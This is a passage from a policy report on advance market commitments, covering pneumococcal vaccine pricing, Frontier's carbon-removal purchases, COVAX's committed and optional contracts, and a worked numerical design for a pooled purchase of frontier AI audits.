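Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would have accepted, which may be well above its production cost. For example, a company might fear that a low price for poor countries would lead richer ones to demand the same. Offering too little also risked more harm than offering too much, because children would die if the companies refused. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2.00 even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk of refusal, though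 they note that the exact figure depends on their assumptions.

A rough version of the calculation shows why. Let *V* be the value of a dose, and suppose the companies would certainly accept $3.50 but would refuse $2.00 with a probability of 4 percent. The higher offer is better if:

*V* − 3.50 > 0.96 × (*V* − 2.00)

This holds whenever a dose is worth more than $39.50, which is plausible for a vaccine that saved a year of healthy life for about $83 at the programme's initial prices. By the same reasoning, a lower offer would be better for a product worth only two or three times its price.

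Even so, Kremer and colleagues think at least one company would probably have joined for less. They point out that both companies kept supplying vaccine after the price fell to $2.90. This is weak evidence, because the factories existed by then, and their own theory predicts that a company that has already built its factory will accept less than it needed at the start. Their other reason is more convincing. One company probably had much higher production costs than the other, yet both accepted the same terms, so the company with lower costs probably earned more than it needed to take part.

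Competing bids could have exposed the difference, but the companies hardly competed on price. In the first round UNICEF wanted 60 million doses a year, and GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million at exactly the maximum price. Since UNICEF needed both companies' doses, neither had much reason to bid lower. The evaluators blame the weak price competition on the Serum Institute's late arrival and on the design of the subsidy. Donors could have asked the companies to open their accounts to an independent accountant, or had them bid for unequal shares of the order, with the lower bidder getting the larger share.

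### Buying carbon removal before the technology is ready

Stripe launched Frontier, a carbon-removal buyer, in April 2022. Its founding members planned to spend an initial $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Pneumococcal vaccines had gone through years of clinical trials before the donors offered their money, whereas many carbon-removal companies had only a small pilot plant or a laboratory process, and nobody knew which methods would become cheap enough to use widely.

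The two markets also differed in demand. Pfizer could sell its vaccine to rich countries at a high price whether or not Gavi bought any. Few customers were obliged to pay for carbon removal, so a new company might have had no other large buyer.

Frontier uses two kinds of contract. It pays young companies a small sum in advance for a small amount of carbon removal, and accepts that some will fail. It signs larger contracts at an agreed price with companies closer to commercial operation, and pays them only when they deliver.

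The two contracts divide the risk differently. Suppose a buyer prepays each of four companies $500,000 to remove 1,000 tonnes, or $500 a tonne. If only one succeeds, the buyer has spent $2 million for 1,000 tonnes, or $2,000 a tonne. That is poor value as a purchase, but the buyer has also funded four experiments and learned which method worked. Prepayment also lets the companies spend the money on equipment and staff before they have removed anything.

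Now suppose the buyer signs a contract with the successful company for 100,000 tonnes at $400 a tonne, payable on delivery. If the company delivers everything, it receives $40 million. If its plant breaks down after 25,000 tonnes, it receives $10 million, and the buyer has still paid $400 for each tonne delivered. But the company itself has to raise the money for the plant. It can show lenders the contract to prove that it has a customer, but they will still worry that the plant might not work.

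Prepayment therefore suits a company that cannot yet borrow, while payment on delivery suits one that can show lenders a working process. Large prepayments to untested companies would put too much of the buyer's money at risk, but paying them only on delivery would mostly help those with rich investors.

These differences also affect how to judge Frontier's progress. Its $925 million is planned spending, and the value of signed contracts may be a poor measure of how much has been paid or how many tonnes have been removed. In the example above, a $40 million contract would count in full when signed, before the company had removed any carbon.

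### Fitting the contract to the product

The vaccine and carbon-removal cases fit a more general result. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, in a formal model, that the best contract depends heavily on how far the product has been developed. Early on, the main uncertainty is whether the product will work, and the supplier usually knows more about this than the buyer, so the buyer mainly risks paying for something that fails. Later, the buyer can read the test results, but the supplier knows more about its own costs, so the buyer's main risk is paying too much.

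The number of suppliers should also depend on the product's stage of development. If nobody has yet made a working product, splitting the reward among several companies gives each less reason to be first and may make the programme more expensive. Once the product exists, several suppliers help to hold down prices and protect supply if one fails. The pneumococcal donors preferred several suppliers for these reasons, but a third joined only in the commitment's last year.

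At either stage, payment on delivery protects the buyer only if the buyer can check what the supplier delivered. Laboratories can test vaccines, and trials can show whether they prevent disease. How easily carbon removal can be checked depends on the method. Meters can measure the carbon dioxide a company captures and pumps underground. But when a company spreads crushed rock on fields to absorb the gas, scientists have to estimate the effect from soil samples and models, and it may take years to appear. A seller paid by the tonne would benefit from a generous estimate, like the sellers of carbon offsets in Section 5, so the buyer should choose and pay whoever does the measuring. An AI audit is even harder to check, because a competent auditor and a careless one may both report finding nothing wrong.

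Buyers should be careful about who writes the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market will lobby for terms that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. For the pneumococcal commitment, a committee with experts in public health, economics, law and the vaccine industry was responsible for approving the specification. A buyer of an immature product should specify the result it wants, such as carbon that stays out of the air for centuries, and leave the method open so that companies with better methods can compete for the contract.

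## COVAX: firm orders, options and a price at which buyers could leave

In 2020, countries could buy Covid-19 vaccines together through COVAX, a purchasing facility that Gavi ran. They could place a firm order or pay more in advance for the right to refuse particular vaccines. A country with a firm order could also ask Gavi to skip any vaccine that cost more than $21.10 a dose, though this did not release it from COVAX. The facility delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021. Scarce supply was the main cause, but the contracts also did nothing to stop rich countries from competing with COVAX for the same vaccines.

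### Why countries pooled their orders

Gavi set up COVAX with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a body that funds vaccine research. Richer countries paid for their own doses, while donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income countries and territories. KFF's *COVAX and the United States* counted 90 countries and eight other economies that had committed to pay for their own.

When countries signed up, manufacturers were still testing their vaccines, and most experimental vaccines fail. If each vaccine had a 20 percent chance of success, independent of the others, a country with a share in ten would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one that worked, compared with 20 percent for a country that ordered from a single manufacturer. Few countries could have afforded ten contracts of their own. Similar vaccines can fail for the same reason, so Gavi wanted a mixture of technologies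 and manufacturers.

Pooling was also meant to help poor countries. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, they had to wait for rich countries to donate surplus doses. COVAX would instead buy for everyone at once and share out the doses as they arrived. As with the pneumococcal vaccine, Gavi also hoped early orders would lead manufacturers to build capacity sooner.

### The two contracts

Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer* describes the two contracts that Gavi offered to self-paying countries, one for committed purchases and one for optional purchases. Under either, a country ordered enough vaccine for 10 to 50 percent of its population, at two doses per person.

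| Term | Committed purchase | Optional purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $1.60 a dose | $3.10 a dose |
| Financial guarantee | $8.95 a dose | $0.40 a dose |
| Expected total cost | $10.55 a dose | $10.55 a dose |
| Right to refuse a vaccine | Only on price, and only if the country chose the $21.10 ceiling when it signed | Any vaccine, for any reason |
| Cost of not taking the doses | The country still pays for them unless it trades them | The country loses its prepaid doses, and Gavi may draw on the guarantee |
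| Place in the queue | Same rules, but a longer wait if the ceiling rules out an early vaccine | Same rules, but possibly a longer wait after a refusal |

The guarantee was a promise, usually from a financial institution, to pay Gavi if the country did not. Gavi calculated the $8.95 by estimating an average cost of $10.55 across the vaccines it was considering and subtracting the $1.60 the country had already paid. Gavi's *Explanatory note* points out that this figure was not a price. Countries would pay whatever price Gavi negotiated for each vaccine, plus a share of COVAX's other costs.

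A country with an optional purchase had two chances to refuse a vaccine. Gavi asked whether the country was interested before signing a deal with the manufacturer, and an interested country could still refuse when Gavi came to confirm the order. Under Gavi's *Template Optional Purchase Arrangement* (2020), however, silence counted as acceptance, so a health ministry that missed the deadline had bought the vaccine. A country that failed to provide the $0.40 guarantee could lose its second chance to refuse.

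Gavi planned to send every country doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 percent of its people, or less if it had ordered less. Countries that paid more in advance could choose which vaccines to accept, but they did not get priority. A country that turned down one of the first vaccines could get its doses later, since it might have to wait for another.

### One country's order

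Gavi gives the example of a country of 70 million people that wants to vaccinate 30 percent of them, which takes 42 million doses. With a committed purchase, the country pays $67.2 million in advance and guarantees $375.9 million. With an optional purchase, it pays $130.2 million in advance and guarantees $16.8 million.

If it takes every dose and the cost turns out as expected, it pays the same total under either contract:

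committed: 42 million × ($1.60 + $8.95) = $443.1 million

optional: 42 million × ($3.10 + $7.45) = $443.1 million

The contracts differ much more if the country does not want the vaccine it is offered. Suppose Gavi allocates it 21 million doses of a vaccine that needs colder storage than its clinics have. Under a committed purchase, the country has already paid $33.6 million towards those doses and owes another $188 million even if it does not take them. Gavi's *Template Committed Purchase Arrangement* (2020) obliges Gavi to make a reasonable effort to find another buyer, and the country may try to trade the doses itself. If both efforts fail, the country has spent about $222 million on vaccine it cannot use.

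With an optional purchase, the country can refuse the vaccine and owe nothing more for the 21 million doses. It loses whatever part of its advance payment Gavi has already spent on that vaccine. If Gavi has spent half, the loss is $65.1 million. If the refusal left Gavi with doses it had to pay for, Gavi could also draw on the guarantee, raising the country's loss to at most $81.9 million. The country would then have to pay for a different vaccine when one became available.

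The price ceiling applied only to committed purchases, because a country with an option could refuse an expensive vaccine anyway. If the first vaccine to win approval cost $25 a dose, Gavi would not allocate any of it to a country that had chosen the ceiling. The country would pay nothing more for that vaccine, but Gavi would keep the $67.2 million it had already paid, and the country would have to stay in the facility and buy cheaper vaccines when they arrived. The template applies the ceiling after crediting the $1.60 down payment, so Gavi would skip the country only if the full price exceeded $22.70 a dose.

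A committed buyer never had to pay more than its original commitment, here $443.1 million, whatever the vaccine's price. This limit protected the country's budget more than the ceiling did. At $15 a dose, $443.1 million would buy about 28 million of the 42 million doses, and the country could choose whether to pay extra for the rest. Without the ceiling, the country could have had to spend the whole sum on only about 16 million doses at $25 each.

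| What happens | Committed purchase | Optional purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Takes all 42 million doses at $10.55 | Pays $443.1 million | Pays $443.1 million |
| Refuses 21 million doses at $10.55 | Pays about $222 million for them anyway | Loses $65.1 million if Gavi has spent half the advance on them, plus up to $16.8 million |
| Vaccine costs $25, ceiling chosen | Gets none of it and pays nothing more for it; stays committed to cheaper vaccines | No ceiling needed; can refuse it |
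| Vaccine costs $25, no ceiling | Pays $443.1 million for about 16 million doses | Can refuse it, or pay the full price |

### Why the option cost more in advance

Gavi expected to spend $5.7 billion before regulators approved any vaccine, mainly on deposits, reserved factory space and larger production lines. It needed another $0.5 billion for financing, insurance and running costs. Divided over 2 billion doses, this came to:

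($5.7 billion + $0.5 billion) ÷ 2 billion = $3.10 a dose

A country with an optional purchase paid its full share of these early costs in cash. A country with a committed purchase paid about half, and Gavi could borrow the remaining $1.50 against the country's promise to buy. Lenders could rely on that promise because the guarantee behind it was irrevocable and payable on demand, whereas a country with an optional purchase could still decline to buy.

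The extra $1.50 was therefore an earlier payment, not an additional charge. Gavi's *COVAX Facility Terms and Conditions for Self-Financing Participants* states that both groups should expect to pay the same total cost per dose, and that Gavi would return any unspent money. In the example, the country with the option had to pay $63 million sooner. In return for the option, it accepted the $0.40 guarantee, a possible delay and the risk of losing its prepaid doses.

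That was not much if many countries refused the same vaccine. If Gavi had firmly ordered 100 million doses at $10.55 each for countries with options, and had already used their advance payments of $3.10 a dose, it would still owe $745 million. If all those countries refused, the guarantees would cover $40 million, and Gavi would have to resell the doses or find the other $705 million elsewhere. Countries with committed purchases would not have to make up the difference, because the contract capped what they owed.

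Gavi planned to limit this risk by asking countries about each vaccine before it signed a deal, and by negotiating options of its own with manufacturers. But those options would have given manufacturers less reason to expand. Gavi also considered insurance, but Citi (2021), which advised COVAX on its finances, thought banks and development banks were unlikely to take on the risk of surplus vaccine. The more freedom Gavi gave countries, the more of the cost of unwanted doses fell on itself or the manufacturers.

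### Who joined and what they received

By 21 September 2020, 64 higher-income economies had joined COVAX, which expected 38 more within days, according to CEPI's *Boost for global response to COVID-19 as economies worldwide formally sign up* (2020). It is unclear how many chose each contract, but both were used. The British government's Contracts Finder site carries an optional purchase agreement, and a South African campaign group has published a committed purchase agreement.

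*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation of COVAX's first two years, found that Britain had pushed for the optional contract. It also found that offering this contract secured the participation of several influential donors, some of whom linked it to their cash donations. Many interviewees considered the contract unfair. Self-paying countries could order vaccine for up to half of their people, while COVAX initially planned to cover only a fifth of the population in donor-funded countries. The richest countries also benefited most from the right to choose.

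The number of economies that joined COVAX was a poor guide to how much vaccine they would order through it. CEPI counted 29 European economies among the 64 because of an agreement with the European Commission. But according to Cooper and colleagues, the European Union had already indicated that it would not buy vaccine jointly through COVAX, as had the United States, China and Russia.

Brazil joined COVAX as insurance in case its other orders failed, but first had to create a new legal framework, which caused delays. Colombia joined because it found buying through COVAX legally simpler than buying directly from manufacturers. In both countries, COVAX contributed little to the number of people vaccinated.

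The first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, and COVAX sent 38 million doses to 100 countries in the next six weeks. This was a quick start, since poor countries have usually waited years for new vaccines. Deliveries then stayed small until late in the year.

| Measure for 2021 | Target or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All doses delivered | 2 billion | Just under 1 billion |
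| Doses for donor-funded countries | 950 million | 833 million |
| Doses for self-paying countries | About 1 billion, under the original plan to split supply equally | About 125 million |

Donor-funded countries received 87 percent of the doses, which leaves 13 percent for self-paying countries. The self-paying share was so low partly because Gavi had changed its plan. By June 2021, Gavi expected to send at least three-quarters of the doses to donor-funded countries, according to its *Report to the Board* (2021).

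COVAX mattered most to the poorest countries, where it supplied 79 percent of the vaccine that arrived in 2021. Among self-paying countries, it supplied 2 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 1.3 percent in high-income ones. By the time of the evaluation, COVAX had delivered 1.9 billion doses, including 1.7 billion to the world's poorest countries.

Roughly half of the doses COVAX had delivered by the end of 2021, about 470 million, were donated. Gavi had deliberately left donated doses out of the original design, but rich countries offered so much surplus that year that COVAX began to accept it. With its purchase contracts alone, COVAX would have met only about a quarter of its target.

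By then, some countries had more doses than they wanted. Governments strongly preferred particular vaccines and were reluctant to accept others, and some received doses close to their expiry date. Some Gavi staff felt under pressure to get countries to accept donations they did not want. Lower-income countries could also buy extra doses with their own money or loans, which Cooper and colleagues think contributed to an oversupply in countries such as Madagascar. It is unclear how much money COVAX lost or recovered on unwanted doses.

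### Separate deals, export limits and late money

COVAX's contracts let a country buy directly from manufacturers and still receive its full share from the facility. Gavi asked members to report such deals but did not penalise them for buying separately. A rich country could therefore place its own orders with several manufacturers and keep COVAX as insurance. In the earlier example, an optional purchase would have cost the country of 70 million people $130.2 million in advance, or less than $2 per person.

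Gavi knew that rich countries would make their own deals, but Cooper and colleagues found that it had not foreseen how many they would make or how quickly. These countries had far more money, and manufacturers served them first. A rule against separate deals would probably not have helped much, because the richest buyers could have stayed out. A milder rule might have worked better, such as moving countries with plenty of vaccine to the back of COVAX's queue so that its doses went first to those without other orders. Until September 2021, Gavi largely ignored countries' other sources of supply when it shared out doses.

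COVAX also relied too heavily on one supplier. The Serum Institute of India was to provide much of the vaccine for lower-income countries, and money from Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped it expand. When infections rose in India in 2021, the Indian government stopped exports and bought vaccine from the enlarged factories for its own people. This helped vaccination in India but left COVAX without its most important supplier for several months. Pooling had protected members against the failure of one vaccine but not against the loss of one country's exports. For that, COVAX would have needed several large suppliers in different countries, but rich buyers had already reserved much of the capacity elsewhere, which made this hard to arrange.

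Money from donors arrived late as well. By December 2020, donors had pledged $2.4 billion for lower-income countries, but Gavi had received only $400 million, mostly because governments needed parliamentary or other approval before they could pay. Gavi could have used its own funds until the pledges arrived, but its audit and finance committee initially prohibited this. Fundraising went much better in 2021, and by the end of the year Gavi had received $8.2 billion.

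The contracts for self-paying countries were better at raising money early. They required cash by 9 October 2020. If these countries had ordered the billion doses in the original plan, they would have paid between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion by that date, depending on which contract they chose. Even the lower figure is four times what donors had paid by December.

### How much the contracts were to blame

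Cooper and colleagues attribute the shortfall in 2021 mainly to COVAX's inability to secure supply, and the figures support this. By June 2021, Gavi had signed deals for 2.155 billion doses for that year, more than its target, but manufacturers did not deliver in time, and it delivered less than half that number, including donations.

The effect of late funding is harder to judge. Earlier cash would have let Gavi sign large orders sooner, but Cooper and colleagues could not establish whether the shortage delayed those deals much, or whether signing earlier would have brought earlier deliveries. India's export halt would have stopped the Serum Institute's shipments no matter when Gavi signed. Gavi was also cautious with the money it had, and some of its early decisions limited the number and size of its deals.

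Gavi's board commissioned this evaluation, and relatively few representatives of lower-income countries took part, but it still criticises Gavi on many points, including its management and its slowness to consult poorer countries. Nobody can say precisely what would have happened without COVAX. Evaluators in a later study for Gavi found no natural or easily constructed comparison.

The optional contract probably did little to reduce supply in 2021, because vaccines were so scarce that manufacturers could sell everything they made, with or without firm orders. The risk to supply would have been greater in a normal market, where a manufacturer might have cancelled a new production line because too few buyers had made firm orders. In 2021 the contract did more harm to fairness, since it gave rich countries a choice that poorer ones did not have.

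A weakness in COVAX's contracts with manufacturers probably mattered more than either of its contracts with countries. The manufacturers owed COVAX a certain number of doses, but the contracts didn't ensure that it could see when its turn would come or who was ahead of it. Cooper and colleagues recommend that future buyers insist on seeing the delivery queue. A buyer could go further and demand a fixed share of each month's production, with penalties for late delivery. If a factory made 50 million doses in a month, a buyer entitled to a fifth would receive 10 million even if another customer offered a higher price. A government could still block exports, but the manufacturer could no longer quietly put other customers first.

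The price ceiling is unlikely to have lost COVAX many orders, because it generally got the lowest prices on the market for lower-income countries. But those low prices may have made it harder to get doses. A manufacturer short of doses has good reason to sell to the customer who pays most. If a rich country offers $25 for a dose and a pool's members will pay no more than $21.10, the rich country will probably get it. Cooper and colleagues advise future buyers to consider how price affects their access to supply. A ceiling works best when buyers can safely wait for a cheaper supplier, and in 2021 waiting meant leaving people unvaccinated during a pandemic.

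## A pooled advance purchase of AI audits, worked through with numbers

Six frontier developers could jointly order twelve audits a year for about $2 million each. If more than three developers left, the price per audit would rise above a $3 million ceiling and the rest could leave too, unless each developer that left paid a fee. Doubling the order before there were more auditors could also push the price above the ceiling, and might add fewer than two audits.

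No published proposal for AI audits appears to combine a pooled purchase with options and a price-based opt-out. The design below borrows those terms from COVAX, and its numbers are illustrative. The closest proposals have only some of these features. The AI Assessment Fund proposed in Tech Policy Press pools developers' money but does not order audits in advance. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) recommended that Britain spend £50 million on prizes and milestone payments for AI assurance technology, which would reward new tools more than audits. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggests an advance commitment for devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones.

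Advance market commitments can cover services as well as products, according to Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment*, so one could cover audits. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists two frontier AI developers, Google and Anthropic, among the backers of the carbon-removal commitment described in Section 7, which has grown from $925 million to $1.8 billion.

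### What the pool would buy

The pool buys audit slots. A slot is eight weeks of work by a team of six, who spend one week preparing, six weeks at the developer and one week writing the report. Each developer takes two slots a year. This is at the lower end of AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels in Section 1, which takes at least a few months. The contract lists the access every developer must give, including models it uses only internally, samples of its logs, records of how it uses its computing hardware, and private interviews with staff.

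Each team can fill six slots in a working year of 48 weeks, so two teams can fill twelve. At Section 3's estimate of $5 million per team, the two teams' fixed costs are $10 million a year. Another $2 million pays for the pool's staff, who schedule the audits and inspect the results, so the total fixed cost, *F*, is $12 million. Each audit adds a cost, *c*, of $1 million for computing, outside specialists, travel, legal review and a second auditor who reruns some of the tests.

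Each of the twelve audits therefore costs $2 million, less than the $3 million in Section 3, because a team makes six short visits a year instead of two long ones. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, so $2 million is plausible for a slot.

An independent manager assigns the auditors, as in the funds in Section 6. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar role for a central body. It would give each evaluator the work that suited it, partly to avoid having half the evaluators study deception while nobody studied some other serious risk. They also considered hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but doubted that this would work in such a closely connected field. Hiding them would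 be impossible here, because the auditors spend six weeks in the developer's offices.

As in the compulsory fund in Section 6, payment does not depend on the findings. To be paid, the auditor must answer each question in the agreed plan or explain why it could not (for example, because the developer refused access). It must also hand over a file that would let another auditor repeat the main steps.

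Paying auditors extra for each fault they find could backfire, as Bova's game-theory model shows. In the model, companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be. A company with a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor finds no faults and earns no bonus. Auditors then stop spending money on good methods, and companies become careless again. Paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught worked better in the model. Adding a bonus for faults made this scheme less effective.

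The threat works in the model only if the payment at risk exceeds the extra cost of careful work. In practice the payment would have to be larger still, because a missed fault may never come to light. Suppose careless work saves an auditor $200,000 and has a 20 percent chance of exposure. The pool would have to hold back more than $1 million, over half the price of the slot, and few nonprofits could wait years for that much of their income. If better inspections raised the chance of exposure to 50 percent, a little over $400,000 would be enough. The model's results were also weaker with about ten AI companies than with fifty, which is a reason for caution in a market of six.

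### How the price changes when developers leave

If the pool buys *n* audits in a year, each one costs:

price = *F*/*n* + *c*

| Developers in the pool | Audits a year | Price per audit | Yearly bill for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 5 | 10 | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| 4 | 8 | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 3 | 6 | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
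| 2 | 4 | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 1 | 2 | $7.0 million | $14.0 million |

Suppose the contract lets any developer leave if the price passes $3 million. The price stays within this ceiling as long as the number of audits is at least:

*F* ÷ (ceiling − *c*) = 12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6

No developer can use the clause while the price is $2 million, so the first departures would have other causes. A developer might go bankrupt, merge with a competitor, stop training frontier models or decline to renew its contract. After three departures, the price would be exactly $3 million and the other three developers would still have to stay. A fourth departure would raise the price to $4 million and allow the last two to leave. If one of them left, the other would have to pay $7 million and would almost certainly leave as well.

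Rising costs could have the same effect. With six developers in the pool, fixed costs could double to $24 million before the price reached the ceiling. With four, they could rise only to $16 million. With three, the price would already be at the ceiling, so even an ordinary pay rise for auditors could make the pool collapse.

Letting each developer choose its own ceiling would make the pool even less stable. Suppose one of the six goes bankrupt, which raises the price to $2.2 million. A developer with a ceiling of $2.1 million then leaves, and the price rises to $2.5 million. Next, a developer with a ceiling of $2.4 million leaves, and the price rises to $3 million. When a third, with a ceiling of $2.8 million, leaves, the price reaches $4 million. The last two have ceilings of $3.5 million, so they leave as well, and the pool is empty even though every member was willing to pay more than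 the original price. With a common ceiling of $3 million, all five would have stayed after the bankruptcy.

### Three ways to keep the pool together

One solution is an exit fee. A developer that leaves the full pool stops paying for two of the twelve slots, which leaves $2 million of fixed costs uncovered. If it pays that amount when it leaves, the price for the others stays at $2 million per audit. After four departures, for example, the fees would total $8 million. The two remaining developers would pay the other $4 million of fixed costs and $4 million for the work on their four audits, or $2 million per audit.

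The developer that leaves still saves $2 million, half of its yearly bill. Developers should deposit the fee when they join, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay it later. In a three-year contract, the fee would be $6 million at the start, $4 million after one year and $2 million after two. If the pool resold the empty slots, it could refund part of the fee.

It is harder to decide whether a developer should owe the fee if it leaves because the price has passed the ceiling. Charging the full fee would make the right to leave worth much less, but charging nothing would let the pool collapse as soon as costs rose. A reasonable compromise would be to charge each departing developer its share of the original fixed costs but none of the increase.

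Alternatively, a sponsor could pay the fixed costs. If it paid the whole $12 million, developers would pay $1 million per audit however many of them left. But if only one stayed, the sponsor would spend $12 million a year to support two audits. Paying half would be better value. Developers would initially pay $1.5 million per audit, and the pool could continue with two developers paying $2.5 million per audit.

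Donors have begun to pay for related work. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to fill gaps in AI testing, including regulators' shortage of capacity. The pool would need a donor to commit for at least the length of its contracts with auditors.

Who pays should also depend on what the money is for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that only money from outside the industry should fund defining what counts as safe or tested, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. A sponsor with a limited budget should therefore fund the writing of audit criteria first and let AI companies pay for software and equipment.

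The contract could also base the ceiling only on what auditors charge, calculated as if the pool were full. Developers could then leave if auditors raised the fixed costs above $24 million, but not because other developers had left. This would stop the chain of departures but trap the remaining developers. If four left, the other two would have to pay $4 million per audit.

| Remedy | Price per audit after four of six developers leave | Who covers the four leavers' $8 million share of fixed costs |
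|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million, and the last two may leave | The last two, if they stay |
| Exit fee | $2 million | The four that left |
| Sponsor pays all fixed costs | $1 million | The sponsor |
| Ceiling on auditors' charges only | $4 million, and the last two must stay | The last two |

An exit fee combined with a ceiling on auditors' charges would probably work best, because it would protect developers both from each other's departures and from overcharging. A sponsor could then keep a smaller sum in reserve for costs the fees did not cover, such as an increase in auditors' pay after several developers left.

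### What an option should cost

A developer that might finish another model this year may want to reserve an extra slot without promising to use it. The auditor has to keep a team available whether or not the slot is used, so reserving it costs $1 million, a one-twelfth share of the fixed costs. Carrying out the audit costs another $1 million.

Suppose developers pay a fee for each option and the usual $2 million if they use it. If they use a share *u* of their options, the auditor breaks even, in millions of dollars per option, when:

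fee + 2*u* = 1 + *u*

fee = 1 − *u*

If developers use half their options, the break-even fee is $0.5 million. A developer pays $2.5 million in total if it uses its option and loses the $0.5 million fee if it doesn't.

This fee is correct only if the forecast is accurate. With four options at $0.5 million each, the auditor breaks even if developers use two. It loses $2 million if they use none and gains $2 million if they use all four. A large accounting firm could accept that risk, but a small nonprofit might have to lay off staff after one bad year.

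The pool wouldn't need a forecast if it charged $1 million for each option and counted that towards the price, as COVAX did with its advance payments. A developer that used its option would then pay another $1 million. The first payment would cover the reservation and the second the audit, so the auditor would break even however many options developers used. But a developer that changed its mind would lose $1 million instead of $0.5 million.

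Even if developers usually left half of their options unused, it would be risky for the manager to sell four options for every two slots it reserved. AI developers watch each other and often release models at about the same time, so all four might want their slots in the same month. Airlines can sell more tickets than seats with less risk because passengers mostly miss their flights for unrelated reasons.

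Options also let developers avoid scrutiny. A developer could test a model itself first and use its option only if the model did well. Developers should therefore use options only for audits beyond the two that each has committed to. Options might be more useful to an insurer or a regulator, which could hold an option on an audit of any developer in the pool and use it after an accident or a worrying report.

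### Why a larger order might buy few extra audits

The $2 million price assumes that two qualified teams are available. By the estimate in Section 3, only about five teams now do long assessments inside developers, so the pool would employ two-fifths of them. Two teams can do about four long assessments a year, and unless the pool trained new people, its twelve short audits would largely replace those.

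What extra money can achieve depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of audits rises when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant, the number of audits, *Q*, depends on the price, *p*, as follows, where *k* is a constant:

*Q* = *kp*^*e*

Total spending is the price times the number of audits:

*pQ* = *kp*^(1 + *e*)

If spending doubles, *p*^(1 + *e*) must double too, so the price is multiplied by 2^(1/(1 + *e*)) and the number of audits by 2^(*e*/(1 + *e*)). The table shows the results for a pool that increases its spending from $24 million to $48 million a year.

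| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in audits | New price | New number of audits | Extra spending per extra audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% | $3.5 million | 13.8 | About $13 million |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | $2.5 million | 19.0 | About $3.4 million |

Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI audits, so both values are assumptions. The lower one is more realistic for the first year, and the higher one might apply after several years, when new teams have had time to form.

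With the lower elasticity, the new price would also be above the $3 million ceiling. Developers could then cancel the order that had caused the increase, and auditors who had just hired people at higher salaries would lose the work. To stay within the ceiling, the pool could increase its spending by at most 66 percent in the first year, which would buy only 11 percent more audits.

The pool should therefore start with twelve slots and announce larger orders for later years, perhaps 18 in the second year and 24 in the third. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports, at least every quarter, on the state of the auditing field, including how many audits it can do and how fast that number is growing. The manager could wait to confirm each increase until these reports show enough qualified teams.

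Training grants would do more than higher fees in the first year. The extra $24 million in the example buys fewer than two additional audits that year if supply is inelastic. The same money would cover the fixed costs of nearly five new teams for a year of training, and each team could fill six slots the next year. Finding almost 30 suitable people would be harder than funding them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. They suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills.

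The pool could combine grants with advance orders. The Social Market Foundation proposed a similar mix for AI assurance technology, with £10 million of seed funding alongside £50 million in prizes and milestone payments.

Without a grant, a new team has to recover its training costs through the price of its audits. If the training year costs $5 million and the pool guarantees only one year of work, the team has to spread that sum over six slots and charge about $2.83 million for each. The price falls to $2.42 million with a two-year order and $2.28 million with a three-year order, which leaves more room below the ceiling. Frontier describes the aim of its carbon-removal purchases as increasing supply instead of competing for what already exists. An audit pool that placed only one-year orders would mostly compete with other buyers for the same five teams.

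### Leaving to avoid a bad report

A developer might say it is leaving over the price when it is worried about what the auditors will find. Suppose it expects a 20 percent chance of a report that would cost it $50 million in lost sales. The expected loss is $10 million, more than twice its yearly bill of $4 million. It would pay a $2 million exit fee to avoid the audit, and a fee large enough to keep it from leaving would probably discourage developers from joining.

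Restricting when developers can leave would help more. The contract could allow departures only during one month of the year, before the manager has assigned auditors or chosen the audit topics. A developer that knew its internal monitoring was poor could still leave, but it would have to decide before learning whether a monitoring expert was coming.

The manager should also announce every departure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public website listing each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. If a developer's entry showed no current audit, its customers and insurers could ask why. They might not care much if the developer left because the price was $3.5 million, but leaving at $2 million would be harder to justify.

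Developers would have a stronger reason to stay in the pool if it covered the risk of accidents as well as the cost of audits. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. A developer that left would presumably lose its insurance, which could be worth far more than two audits. Dattani works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from the idea. The mutual would also face the difficulties described in Section 4, such as the lack of data on accidents.

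### Buyers who bargain together

Once the auditors have hired their teams, six developers that buy together could force the price down towards the added cost of $1 million. This is the hold-up problem from Section 7, and an advance order only postpones it until the order expires. The manager should therefore agree on the next order at least a year before the current one ends, and base the price on an inspection of the auditors' costs.

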